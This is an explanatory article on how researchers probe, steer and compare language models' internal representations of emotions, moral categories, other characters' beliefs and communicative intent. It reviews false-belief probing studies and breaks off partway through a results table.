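# Whether language models represent moral, emotional and intentional concepts consistently

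## How concepts are read from a model, and what it means for two models to share one

A large language model computes many intermediate numbers as it predicts what comes next in a text. For about a decade, researchers have trained simple classifiers on these numbers to find out what information they carry. Early studies looked for basic features of language, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a sentence. Later studies look for concepts from human life, and many examine moral content, emotions, what another person believes, or what a speaker is trying to achieve. Researchers want to know whether a model represents such a concept internally, whether different models represent it the same way, and whether the representation resembles what people mean by the word.

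This work requires access to a model's internals. Outsiders have this access only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized models of this kind. The main exception is Anthropic's study of the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its commercial model from 2025.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has one running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step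 at layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h with subscript ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately. Since every layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have contributed.

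*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) uses Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The smallest has 26 layers and represents each token with 2,304 numbers at each layer, while the largest has 46 layers and uses 4,608 numbers. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 920 vectors in the largest model, and a researcher has to decide which to look at. Some researchers average over all the tokens of a text, some take only the last token, and some take the position just before the model begins its reply. These choices may give different results.

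Most of the studies assume that a concept corresponds to a concept direction, which is a direction in this space of thousands of dimensions along which texts that involve the concept differ from texts that do not. If so, the strength of the concept in a text is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It fails in others, where a model encodes something along a curve or across several interacting dimensions.

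### Finding a concept direction

One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, does this for six moral categories in small open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For each category there are 40 pairs of sentences, one sentence with the moral content and one neutral sentence of similar length, syntax and topic. The model processes every sentence, and the activations at a given layer, averaged over the sentence, give one vector h of 2,048 numbers. The probe then computes

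$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where p is the estimated probability that the sentence is the moral one, w is a list of 2,048 weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit 32 of the pairs; the other 8 serve as a test. Afterwards the weights themselves become the object of interest. Divided by its own length, w is a unit vector that points straight across the boundary between the two classes, and that is the concept direction.

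With 64 training sentences and 2,049 adjustable numbers, many boundaries would separate the classes perfectly, so a probe can be accurate while its direction is mostly noise. Reblitz-Richardson checks for this by redrawing the training pairs at random 200 times, retraining the probe each time, and measuring the cosine between each new direction and the original. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. A direction counts as stable if the average cosine is above 0.8.

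The other common recipe, difference of means, involves no training at all:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{concept texts}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{contrast texts})$$

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built "emotion vectors" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories written by the model. For each of 171 emotions, they had it write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that account for half the variation there, and removed those directions from every emotion vector, since whatever varies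 in neutral text is probably not emotion.

The contrast texts matter as much as the concept texts. Reblitz-Richardson compares moral sentences with neutral ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares one moral category with the others, or with breaches of mere convention. A direction found by comparing care texts with neutral text includes whatever all moral text has in common, but most of that common part cancels when the comparison is with other moral text. The two directions are therefore different, though both might be called a "care direction".

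The two methods don't always agree. Suppose concept texts differ from contrast texts by (1, 1) on average, but the second number also varies widely for an unrelated reason, such as text length. Difference of means still gives the direction (1, 1), while a well-trained probe puts nearly all its weight on the first number because the second is a poor indicator of the concept.

A third tool starts without any concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

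$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + b$$

Each direction d is an SAE feature, and f is how active it is. Researchers label a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. Features are appealing because they are often narrower than a probe's direction. But Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although frequent and clear-cut features tend to recur. So if researchers find a "betrayal" feature in one model and not in another, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

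### What a probe shows, and what steering shows

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may never use the information, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept.

A common concern is that a probe detects vocabulary rather than the concept. Sad stories contain words like "funeral", and a probe for sadness could succeed by detecting them. The standard check is a lexical baseline, a classifier that gets only the words of the text. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tests both classifiers on phrasings that neither met in training, so that the probe's success counts as evidence only where word counts fail. Kwon also estimates chance accuracy by shuffling the labels and retraining, since a probe with thousands of inputs and a hundred examples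 can score above 50% even on random labels.

Steering goes a step further and changes the activations while the model runs:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

If adding a direction for fear makes the output more fearful, the direction can affect output, which no probe could establish. The number α sets the strength of the addition, which researchers usually express relative to the typical length of the residual-stream vector. Sofroniew and colleagues used half that length in an experiment on the model's stated preferences. Other studies have used up to twice that length, which makes the added vector larger than the activation it is added to.

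Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that people tend to conflate: a feature tracks a concept, editing it changes behaviour, its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour, and the model's own computation depends on it. To test the third, they take two matched inputs, copy the feature's value from the one that shows the behaviour into the one that does not, and measure how much of the natural difference in behaviour this reproduces. In an invented example, a model declines 80 per cent of questions about obscure people and 10 per cent of questions about famous ones. If copying the feature's value from the first group into the second raises the 10 per cent to 17, the feature accounts for a tenth of the difference. Copying in the other direction, or restoring the feature after an earlier edit has disturbed it, tests the fourth claim.

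Their main case is an SAE feature in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that is more active on names the model lacks information about. Strong steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer, but setting it to values that occur on real inputs has almost no effect. A direction for refusing requests, which they tested as a control, did have an effect at natural values, so their test can detect such an effect where one exists. Steering results for morality and emotion likewise show that a direction can change a model's behavior, but not whether it ordinarily does.

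The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks a concept because the concept never shows in its replies. The concept may still be present in the model's activations, since the readout can fail to use information that is there. The readout is Kwon's term for the part of the processing that turns a model's representations into its replies.

### Four kinds of concept

Nearly all the studies take their moral categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed. In this theory, moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Care, fairness and (where included) liberty form an "individualizing" group that protects individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form a "binding" group that holds communities together. The main rival is the Theory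 of Dyadic Morality, which reduces all these concerns to perceived harm. Surveys, as Yu and colleagues summarise them, tend to find several correlated dimensions, which gives some support to both theories.

The dispute can be expressed in terms of the cosines between a model's moral directions. If they were all near 1, the model would have a single detector for moral content, which is roughly what a harm-based theory predicts. Cosines near 0 would mean that the moral categories are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson uses "integration" for the range in between, where the directions are distinct but related. Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care lies closer to fairness than to authority.

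Researchers compare a model's emotion vectors with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and gloom is low. James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published such ratings for emotion words in 1977, and 45 of their words are among the 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues used. To make the comparison, researchers find the direction along which the emotion vectors spread out most (the first principal component), then the next such direction at right angles to it, and correlate the emotions' positions on these axes with the human ratings. The ratings play no part in choosing the axes, so if the first axis matches valence, that is a finding about the model, or at least about the stories.

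Another person's belief is harder to isolate, because most beliefs are true and a true belief matches the facts. Psychologists address this with the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, but most children under about four say the box. To answer correctly, a child must keep Sally's belief separate from the facts. To study language models, researchers write many such stories, each paired with a version in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, and train a probe to tell from the model's activations whether Sally's belief is true or false.

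Communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve with a message, as distinct from its literal content. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who separated what a speaker says from what the speaker means. "It's cold in here" describes a room, but it may well also be a request to shut the window. Intent also differs from belief in the sense above, because it concerns what the listener should do rather than how things are, as Sally's belief about the marble does. For morality and emotion, researchers can compare a model's geometry with an existing map of human judgments. They have no such map for belief or intent, so they choose a contrast and check whether the model's activations separate its two sides.

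### Why two models' vectors cannot be compared directly

Suppose that model A has only two numbers per token and these three emotion vectors:

- happy (1, 0)
- sad (−1, 0)
- angry (−0.6, 0.8)

Model B has the same vectors, turned by 90 degrees:

- happy (0, 1)
- sad (0, −1)
- angry (−0.8, −0.6)

The cosine between the two "happy" vectors is 0. By that measure the models have nothing in common on the subject of happiness. Worse, B's happy has a cosine of 0.8 with A's angry, so a naive search for the nearest match would pair those two. Yet within each model everything is in its place. Happy and angry have cosine −0.6 in A and −0.6 in B, and the full table of cosines is identical:

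| | happy | sad | angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| sad | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| angry | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The same is true of real models. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation on the residual stream singles out particular axes, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the model's outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that start training from different random numbers to end up with the same orientation. Often the models also have different numbers of dimensions, and the cosine between a vector of 2,304 numbers and one of 4,608 is undefined.

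Researchers have two main ways around this. One is to compare similarity tables like the one above, which avoids directly comparing one model's vectors with another's. The technique comes from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis. For 171 emotions, each table has 171 rows and columns, and a single score measures how closely two tables agree.

The other way is to find the rotation. A Procrustes map is the best rotation, possibly with a mirror flip and a single rescaling, for laying one model's vectors over another's. With a and b for the vectors of the same concept in the two models, it minimises

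$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - s\,R\,a_i \rVert^2$$

over all rotations R and scale factors s. The map may not stretch one direction more than another, so it cannot manufacture agreement by bending the space. When the models differ in width, a close relative of a rotation fits the smaller space into the larger or projects the larger onto the smaller.

A map should be tested on vectors that weren't used to fit it, since matching the ones that were proves little. In the toy case, happy and angry are enough to fix the map, which then sends A's sad to (0, −1), exactly where B's sad lies. Happy and sad would not have been enough, because they lie on one line. The map could flip the space about that line or not, so angry could land in the right place or at its mirror image. Hollowell's version fits the map on four fifths of the 171 emotions, predicts the rest, and counts a prediction as correct if the nearest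 vector in the second model belongs to the right emotion.

This tests how the emotions lie relative to one another, but not where they lie relative to everything else in the model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) runs that second, harder test on models that process images as well as text. It fits the alignment on neutral pictures only, then applies it to emotion vectors not used in the fit.

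Any such score should be compared with the score unrelated models would get by chance, which is above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that several popular measures give positive scores to unrelated representations, and that the spurious part grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples. This ratio is high in concept studies, which have thousands of dimensions and often fewer than 200 concepts. Measures that only count shared nearest neighbours do better because their chance level doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With 171 concepts and ten neighbours each, unrelated models share 10 in 170 neighbours by chance. Searching for the best-matching layers adds another bias. A 42-layer model and a 46-layer model have 1,932 pairs of layers, and the highest of that many scores will look good even if all of them are noise.

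To check how high the score could be by chance, researchers can keep the first model's vectors in order, shuffle which of the second model's vectors goes with which concept, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If the original procedure searched for the best layer, every repetition must do so too. The real score is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the shuffled ones. The three emotions in the toy example can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

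Shuffling does not control for vocabulary. If two models process the same stories, word counts alone would produce somewhat similar tables. Comparing models therefore requires a lexical baseline, just as probing a single model does.

### Four questions

With these tools the issue of whether models represent human concepts consistently breaks up into four questions that one can test separately.

1. Do models agree with one another? The comparison may be between sizes of one model, or between families from different developers, which is the more demanding case.
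2. Do they agree with people? Two models might share a layout of the emotions to the last detail and both depart from how people rate them.
3. Does a representation survive training? A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and act as an assistant, and later fine-tuning can change it again.
4. Does a representation survive a change of text or method? If the direction for fear moves when dialogues replace stories, it was partly a direction for stories. The same goes for a result that holds at one layer and disappears at the next.

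If separately trained systems arrive at the same human concepts, those concepts may be ones that any capable learner would find, which would be a special case of the hypothesis that models converge on shared representations. The models may also agree because they learned from much the same human writing and picked up its regularities. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that an internal state can correlate with many things at once, and that comparing how such states are arranged cannot settle which of those things a state stands for. For example, two models could match perfectly on a direction that researchers have labelled "harm" but that tracks violent words in both models.

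## Experiments with false-belief stories

In a false-belief story, the plot determines what each character believes, so researchers can score a probe's answers as right or wrong without collecting human ratings. Much of the work on models' internals follows the design of *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), which used stories from BigToM, a test set that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues generated from templates in 2023. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The story has two possible endings, which differ in whether Noor sees the swap.

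### Two labels for one statement

Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and gave each pair of story and statement two labels. The "oracle" label records whether the statement is true, and the "protagonist" label records whether Noor believes it.

| | "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true in fact, true for Noor | false in fact, false for Noor |
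| Noor does not see the swap | true in fact, false for Noor | false in fact, true for Noor |

They fed these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and recorded activations at the last token from the attention heads rather than the residual stream. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel and each produce a small vector. With one probe per head, there were 1,024 probes for each label.

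Probes could decode the oracle label from many attention heads, and the best probe reached 97.8 per cent accuracy. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads performed at chance. A small group of heads did better, and the ten best were all in the same layer, about a third of the way through the model. The paper's main text reports accuracy above 80 per cent for this group, but the best head averaged 78.3 per cent over 100 random splits of the data.

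Accuracy here is better compared with 75 per cent than with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Noor's label depends on how two facts combine: either the statement is true and she saw the swap, or it is false and she did not. If a head's vector held only those two facts, each along its own direction, the four cells of the table would form a square with equal labels at opposite corners. A straight boundary could classify at most three of the four corners correctly, which gives 75 per cent. Zhu and colleagues tested their top ten heads against this figure, and all ten passed, by between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points. These heads therefore probably hold the combination, but the margin is small, and the correction for multiple tests covers only ten heads even though they were the best of 1,024.

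Another probe predicted both labels at once, which makes four classes. The best head scored 79.0 per cent, where guessing would score 25. This doesn't show that the model combined the two facts into anything like Noor's belief. The four classes are the corners of the square, so a four-way linear probe can pick out each one even if the head represents the two facts separately.

### Steering the answers

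Next, Zhu and colleagues had the model read a story and choose between two answers about what the character believes. Mistral was right 95 per cent of the time when the character had seen the change, but only 33 per cent when the character had not, because it mostly chose the answer that matched the facts. GPT-4 scored 99 and 98 per cent on the same questions, so this was a weakness of small models even then. The researchers shifted the activations of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes along a chosen direction at every token Mistral generated. They did the same with DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an open-weight model of similar size. The table shows the percentage of right answers, and "both" means the model answered both versions of a story correctly.

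| Direction added | Mistral, saw | Mistral, did not see | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, saw | DeepSeek, did not see | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| True for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| False in fact | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| True for the character and false in fact | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

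The direction for the character's own belief, the obvious candidate for a "belief direction", had almost no effect. The large effects came from the joint direction, which Zhu and colleagues took from the four-way probe.

Steering Mistral along the joint direction nearly doubled the share of stories for which it got both versions right. The same steering was applied to every story, so it could not have supplied information about who saw what in a particular one. That information must have come from the model's own processing, where a strong bias towards the facts had been masking it. The result for DeepSeek was less encouraging. Steering made the outdated answer more common, which improved accuracy when the character had missed the change but reduced it when the character had seen it. The share of stories with both versions right hardly changed, and steering in a random direction did slightly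 better.

Pushing Mistral along the joint direction also raised its accuracy on other questions about false-belief stories. Accuracy rose from 30 to 40 per cent when the model predicted what the character would do next, and from 22 to 38 per cent when it inferred a belief from an action. On the second task, however, accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 91 to 73 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not change, so the push did not simply disrupt the model.

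### Size, tuning and wording

Two chat models of one size are too few to show whether such representations are common. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, tested 12 models from two families on the same kind of story. The models were Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in base and chat versions, and Pythia, a family trained on public data, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers probed the residual stream at the last token rather than individual attention heads.

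Even the smallest Pythia model reached 95 per cent accuracy on the oracle label, and larger models approached 100 per cent within a few layers. The protagonist label was harder for every model. Accuracy was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones, to about 80 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model and about 60 per cent in the largest Pythia. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this gap to Llama-2's training data, which contained nearly seven times as many tokens. Accuracy rose with model size within each family. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and up to 26 in a Pythia model of similar size, but very little in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

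In two controls, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, and probes restricted to a small number of principal components kept most of their accuracy, so the Llama-2 results do not come from probes with too many adjustable weights. Pythia's scores on the real labels were too low for a useful comparison with the shuffled ones, and were below the 75 per cent that a linear probe could reach from the two separate facts. Of the two model families, only Llama-2 therefore provides firm evidence of representing other people's beliefs.

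They then varied the prompt in four ways:

- ten random tokens before the statement
- a second statement, taken from a different story
- a note that the statement refers to the end of the story
- a sentence giving the character's initial belief

For the protagonist label, only the last of these improved accuracy, which is unsurprising because the character's initial belief is the right answer in a false-belief story. The other three generally lowered accuracy, including the note about timing, which the researchers had expected to help. The effect of the random tokens is the most worrying because they have no bearing on the story, whereas the model could confuse a second statement with the first. Accuracy for the oracle label hardly fell, and was still around 95 per cent in the worst case, when the second statement was added.

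The oracle label may be so stable because of how the BigToM stories are written. The change always happens, so a statement about the later state is always true and a statement about the earlier one is always false. The change is also usually for the worse, as when a cat crushes the tomatoes, the flowers wilt, a wave damages the coral or the power fails. A probe could therefore get many oracle labels right from the statement alone, by learning that "wilted" tends to be true and "fresh" tends to be false. That would explain how a model with 70 million parameters reaches 95 per cent, and why stray tokens do not reduce accuracy. This shortcut does not work for the protagonist label, because each statement is true for the character in one version of the story and false in the other. Shuffling the labels does not rule the shortcut out, since it would also break the link between "wilted" and "true".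 A lexical baseline on the statements would test for it. Until someone runs one, it remains possible that the oracle label is more robust than the protagonist label partly because vocabulary predicts it.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the Llama-2 models. They used the difference in mean activations between stories followed by the right belief and stories followed by the wrong one, rather than probe weights. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47 to 91 per cent, compared with 59 per cent using the method of Zhu and colleagues. In the 70-billion-parameter base model it rose from 78 to 95 per cent, while the older method had no effect. Accuracy rose on both versions of the story, unlike in DeepSeek, so a general push towards outdated answers cannot explain the gain. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret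 the vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. But one set of texts also ends with correct answers and the other with incorrect ones, so a direction for correct answers might have much the same effect.

### How a model retrieves a belief

Probes and steering do not show how a model gets from the story to the answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers. They wrote simpler stories, in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. Unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the right answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown".

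The mechanism relies on ordering IDs, a term from earlier work by Qin Dai and colleagues. An ordering ID is a small component of a token's activation that marks a character, an object or a state as the first or second of its kind in the story, whatever the word happens to be. Bob is the first character here, the bottle the first object and beer the first state. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model proceeds as follows:

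1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Bob" and "bottle" carry the marks "first character" and "first object".
2. Copies of both marks reach the token "beer". In layers 33 to 38 that token holds them together with its own mark, "first state", and this ties character, object and state together.
3. The words "Bob" and "bottle" in the question pick up the same two marks, which arrive at the last token of the prompt by layer 34.
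4. The marks at the last token match those at "beer", and attention brings back "first state". From layer 34 to layer 52 the last token holds this mark but not yet the word.
5. Between layers 52 and 56 a second match, this time on "first state", brings back the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In each, the model has earlier placed copies of the same mark at two tokens, and attention at the later token uses its copy to find the other. The matching is ordinary attention:

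$$q_t = W_Q\, r_t, \qquad k_s = W_K\, r_s, \qquad \alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here r is the residual stream at the later token t or the earlier token s, the two W's are learned matrices, d_k is the number of entries in q and k, and α is the share of t's attention that goes to s. If both tokens hold the same mark, the dot product is large, and the head copies other content from s to t. Prakash and colleagues use programming terms, calling the copy of the mark at the later token a pointer, the copy at the earlier token an address, and the copied content the payload.

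The evidence comes from experiments that copy activations from one run of the model into another, each using 80 pairs of stories. In one experiment, the original question asks about Carla's cup, and the answer is "coffee". In the second run, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the output changed to "tea", so by that depth the activation carries the word itself. When they did it in layers 34 to 52, the output changed to "beer", which is wrong in both runs but is the first state in the original story. The copied activation must therefore have carried the mark "first state".

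They tested step 2 by reversing the order of the story's two sentences, so that "beer" and "coffee" exchanged their marks. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from this run to the same words in the original run. This changed none of the words, but in layers 33 to 38 it flipped the answer to the other drink. To locate the source of the marks, they swapped the activations at the characters and objects. This flipped the answer only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of the marks changed together and still matched, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

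### When one character sees another act

Some of the stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which changes the right answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues swapped activations between stories with and without this sentence. Swapping them at the added sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, while swapping them at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither swap changed the answer alone, but doing both at once changed it in every layer from 10 onwards.

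A third lookback would produce this gap, because the visibility sentence holds one copy of a mark and the later tokens hold another, and changing only one copy breaks the match. What this lookback retrieves is less certain. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the swaps lost much of their effect. They tentatively infer that the model retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character, which it can then use to find the contents of Carla's cup when asked about Bob.

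The same swaps gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Alibaba, so the mechanism appears in two model families from different developers. Prakash and colleagues could not look for it more widely because most models failed the task. Of the 15 they screened, only these three answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly both with and without visibility sentences. Google's Gemma-3-27B answered 53 per cent of questions correctly without them and 39 per cent with them. When the stories included a third character, object and drink, all three successful models still succeeded without visibility sentences but failed with them. In the expanded stories without visibility sentences, Qwen2.5-14B used the same lookbacks.

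Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about belief. The prompt states the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, so the model does not have to supply that principle itself. Also, nobody in the restaurant stories holds a false belief, because nothing changes after Bob and Carla have filled their containers. Each of them is either right about a container's contents or does not know them. Prakash and colleagues tested false beliefs with BigToM, where they could repeat only some of the swaps. Those swaps gave evidence of the same steps at similar depths in Llama-3-70B.

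### Stories in video

In BigToM, a sentence states whether the character sees the change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built a test called GridToM in which what a character can see depends on the layout of a building. It has 1,296 short videos with written descriptions. Two figures move around a grid with three rooms, and a closed door hides whatever happens behind it. Each story has a true-belief and a false-belief version.

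Li and colleagues probed the attention heads of two models that accept video, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads from the middle layers to the last separated correct from incorrect accounts of what the character believes, whereas only a small group had done so in Mistral. Li and colleagues attribute this spread to the simplicity of the grid world. The labels may also have made the task easier, because an example could count as incorrect if the belief was wrong or if the video showed the wrong viewpoint. A probe might reject some examples with the wrong viewpoint by detecting how much of the map is hidden, without any information about belief. Li and colleagues also report that shifting the most sensitive heads along the probe directions improved the models' answers, as Zhu and colleagues had found with text.

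### Beliefs or story templates

A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that the model represents beliefs. In BigToM, a simple rule gives every label for what the protagonist believes. If the story contains "does not see" or "does not notice", the label is the earlier state, and otherwise it is the later one. A probe that detects the result of this rule would be hard to distinguish from one that detects a belief.

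Zhu and colleagues partly address this objection by repeating their probing on ToMi, an older test set whose stories never say that a character "does not see" something. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. To work out where Evelyn will look, a model has to connect her absence with the move. Attention heads that did well on one test set tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86 between their accuracies. Steering Mistral on ToMi with directions from BigToM raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent, which would be hard to explain if the directions tracked only the phrase "does not see". But accuracy over all questions rose only from 66.0 to 67.9 per cent, and the directions found on the two test sets were only moderately similar.

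The swapping experiments are stronger evidence against a shallow template. A model that had only learned which words go with which answers would be unlikely to output "beer" in the experiment above, where "beer" was the right answer in neither run. Llama-3-70B follows much the same procedure for the restaurant stories and for BigToM, but Prakash and colleagues found that it holds the marks in different subspaces, meaning different sets of directions, for each. A probe trained on one kind of story could therefore fail on another even though the model is doing the same thing in both. This may partly explain why probe accuracy is so sensitive to wording.

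A related objection to the tests themselves is that models can score highly on false-belief stories using quite different methods. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models trained directly on the right answers do well on current tests and generalise to new ones, without being trained to reason step by step about mental states. When trained with reinforcement learning instead, which rewards correct answers, 7-billion-parameter models learned to write out who believes what, but smaller ones reached high accuracy without meaningful reasoning.

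Much of the difficulty of these tests may also lie in following the plot. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates keeping track of where everything is from working out what a character believes about it, two tasks that most tests combine. Once a model has a reliable record of the state of the world, the remaining gap in belief reasoning is much smaller than earlier end-to-end scores suggested. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that false-belief accuracy rises with model size in the Olmo2 family, and likewise treats tracking the situation as a likely prerequisite for attributing beliefs. If it is, the rise in probe accuracy that Bortoletto and colleagues found in larger models could come mainly from better tracking of objects in the stories, such as pitchers and milk.

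The lookbacks fit that interpretation quite well. Linking Bob, the bottle and beer would be just as useful for answering "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which doesn't involve belief. Only the visibility lookback depends on what a character can see, and the tested models could no longer solve that part of the task when there were three characters.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) goes further and argues that language models use shared machinery to separate reality from various alternatives to it. In its texts, an object has one colour "in reality" and another in an alternative space. Separate probes are used to look for each colour in three models from unrelated families, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. If a model represents a false belief as one such space, a protagonist probe may respond in the same way to what a character imagines or what a photograph shows. False-belief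 stories alone cannot settle this, because the only alternative to reality they contain is what somebody believes.

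## Experiments with identical messages and different intents

Unlike the beliefs in a false-belief story, a message sender's intent is often unclear, because people use the same words for different purposes. Kwon, an independent researcher, built an experiment on this ambiguity in which two messages end in exactly the same words, and only the clause before them shows what the sender hopes to get in reply.

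### The birdhouse messages

In each pair of messages, someone shares something they made. Both birdhouse messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender first writes "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one" and wants recognition. In the other, the sender first writes "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish" and wants critique. Kwon wrote eight openings of each kind and used them with 60 objects to make 120 messages.

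The first model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers. Kwon recorded its activations at the last position before the reply and trained a linear probe on them to predict which kind of message the model had received. Both messages end with the same text, so any difference in the activations at that position comes from the opening, through attention.

Attention could carry forward the sender's purpose or just a word such as "blunt", so a probe might succeed by matching words. To rule this out, Kwon trained the probe on seven of the eight pairs of openings, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until every pair had served as the test. A lexical baseline trained the same way scored 48 per cent, about chance, because the words that indicated intent in seven pairs did not help with the eighth. The probe scored 74 per cent at layer 6, 94 per cent at layer 18 and 100 per cent at layer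 24. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61 per cent at these layers. In a version without the precautions, where vocabulary could reveal the label, the probe scored 100 per cent even at layer 6. The information that carries over to new wordings therefore seems to increase with depth.

The lexical baseline is weak, though, because it treats all words as unrelated. Learning that "flaws" goes with critique would not help it with "weaknesses". A language model's vectors for these two words are probably similar even before the first layer, so a classifier trained on the average of such vectors would be a stricter comparison. The perfect score is also based on only 16 openings by one writer, regardless of how many objects follow them. It shows that the model groups openings with similar meanings, but does not yet show that it groups them by purpose.

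### Requests, hints and warmth

Kwon ran several harder versions of the test and added two other contrasts. The table gives the percentage of messages each classifier labelled correctly.

| How the sender's wish appears | Models | Probe | Lexical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening states a wish for recognition or critique | 6 | 100 | 46 to 48 |
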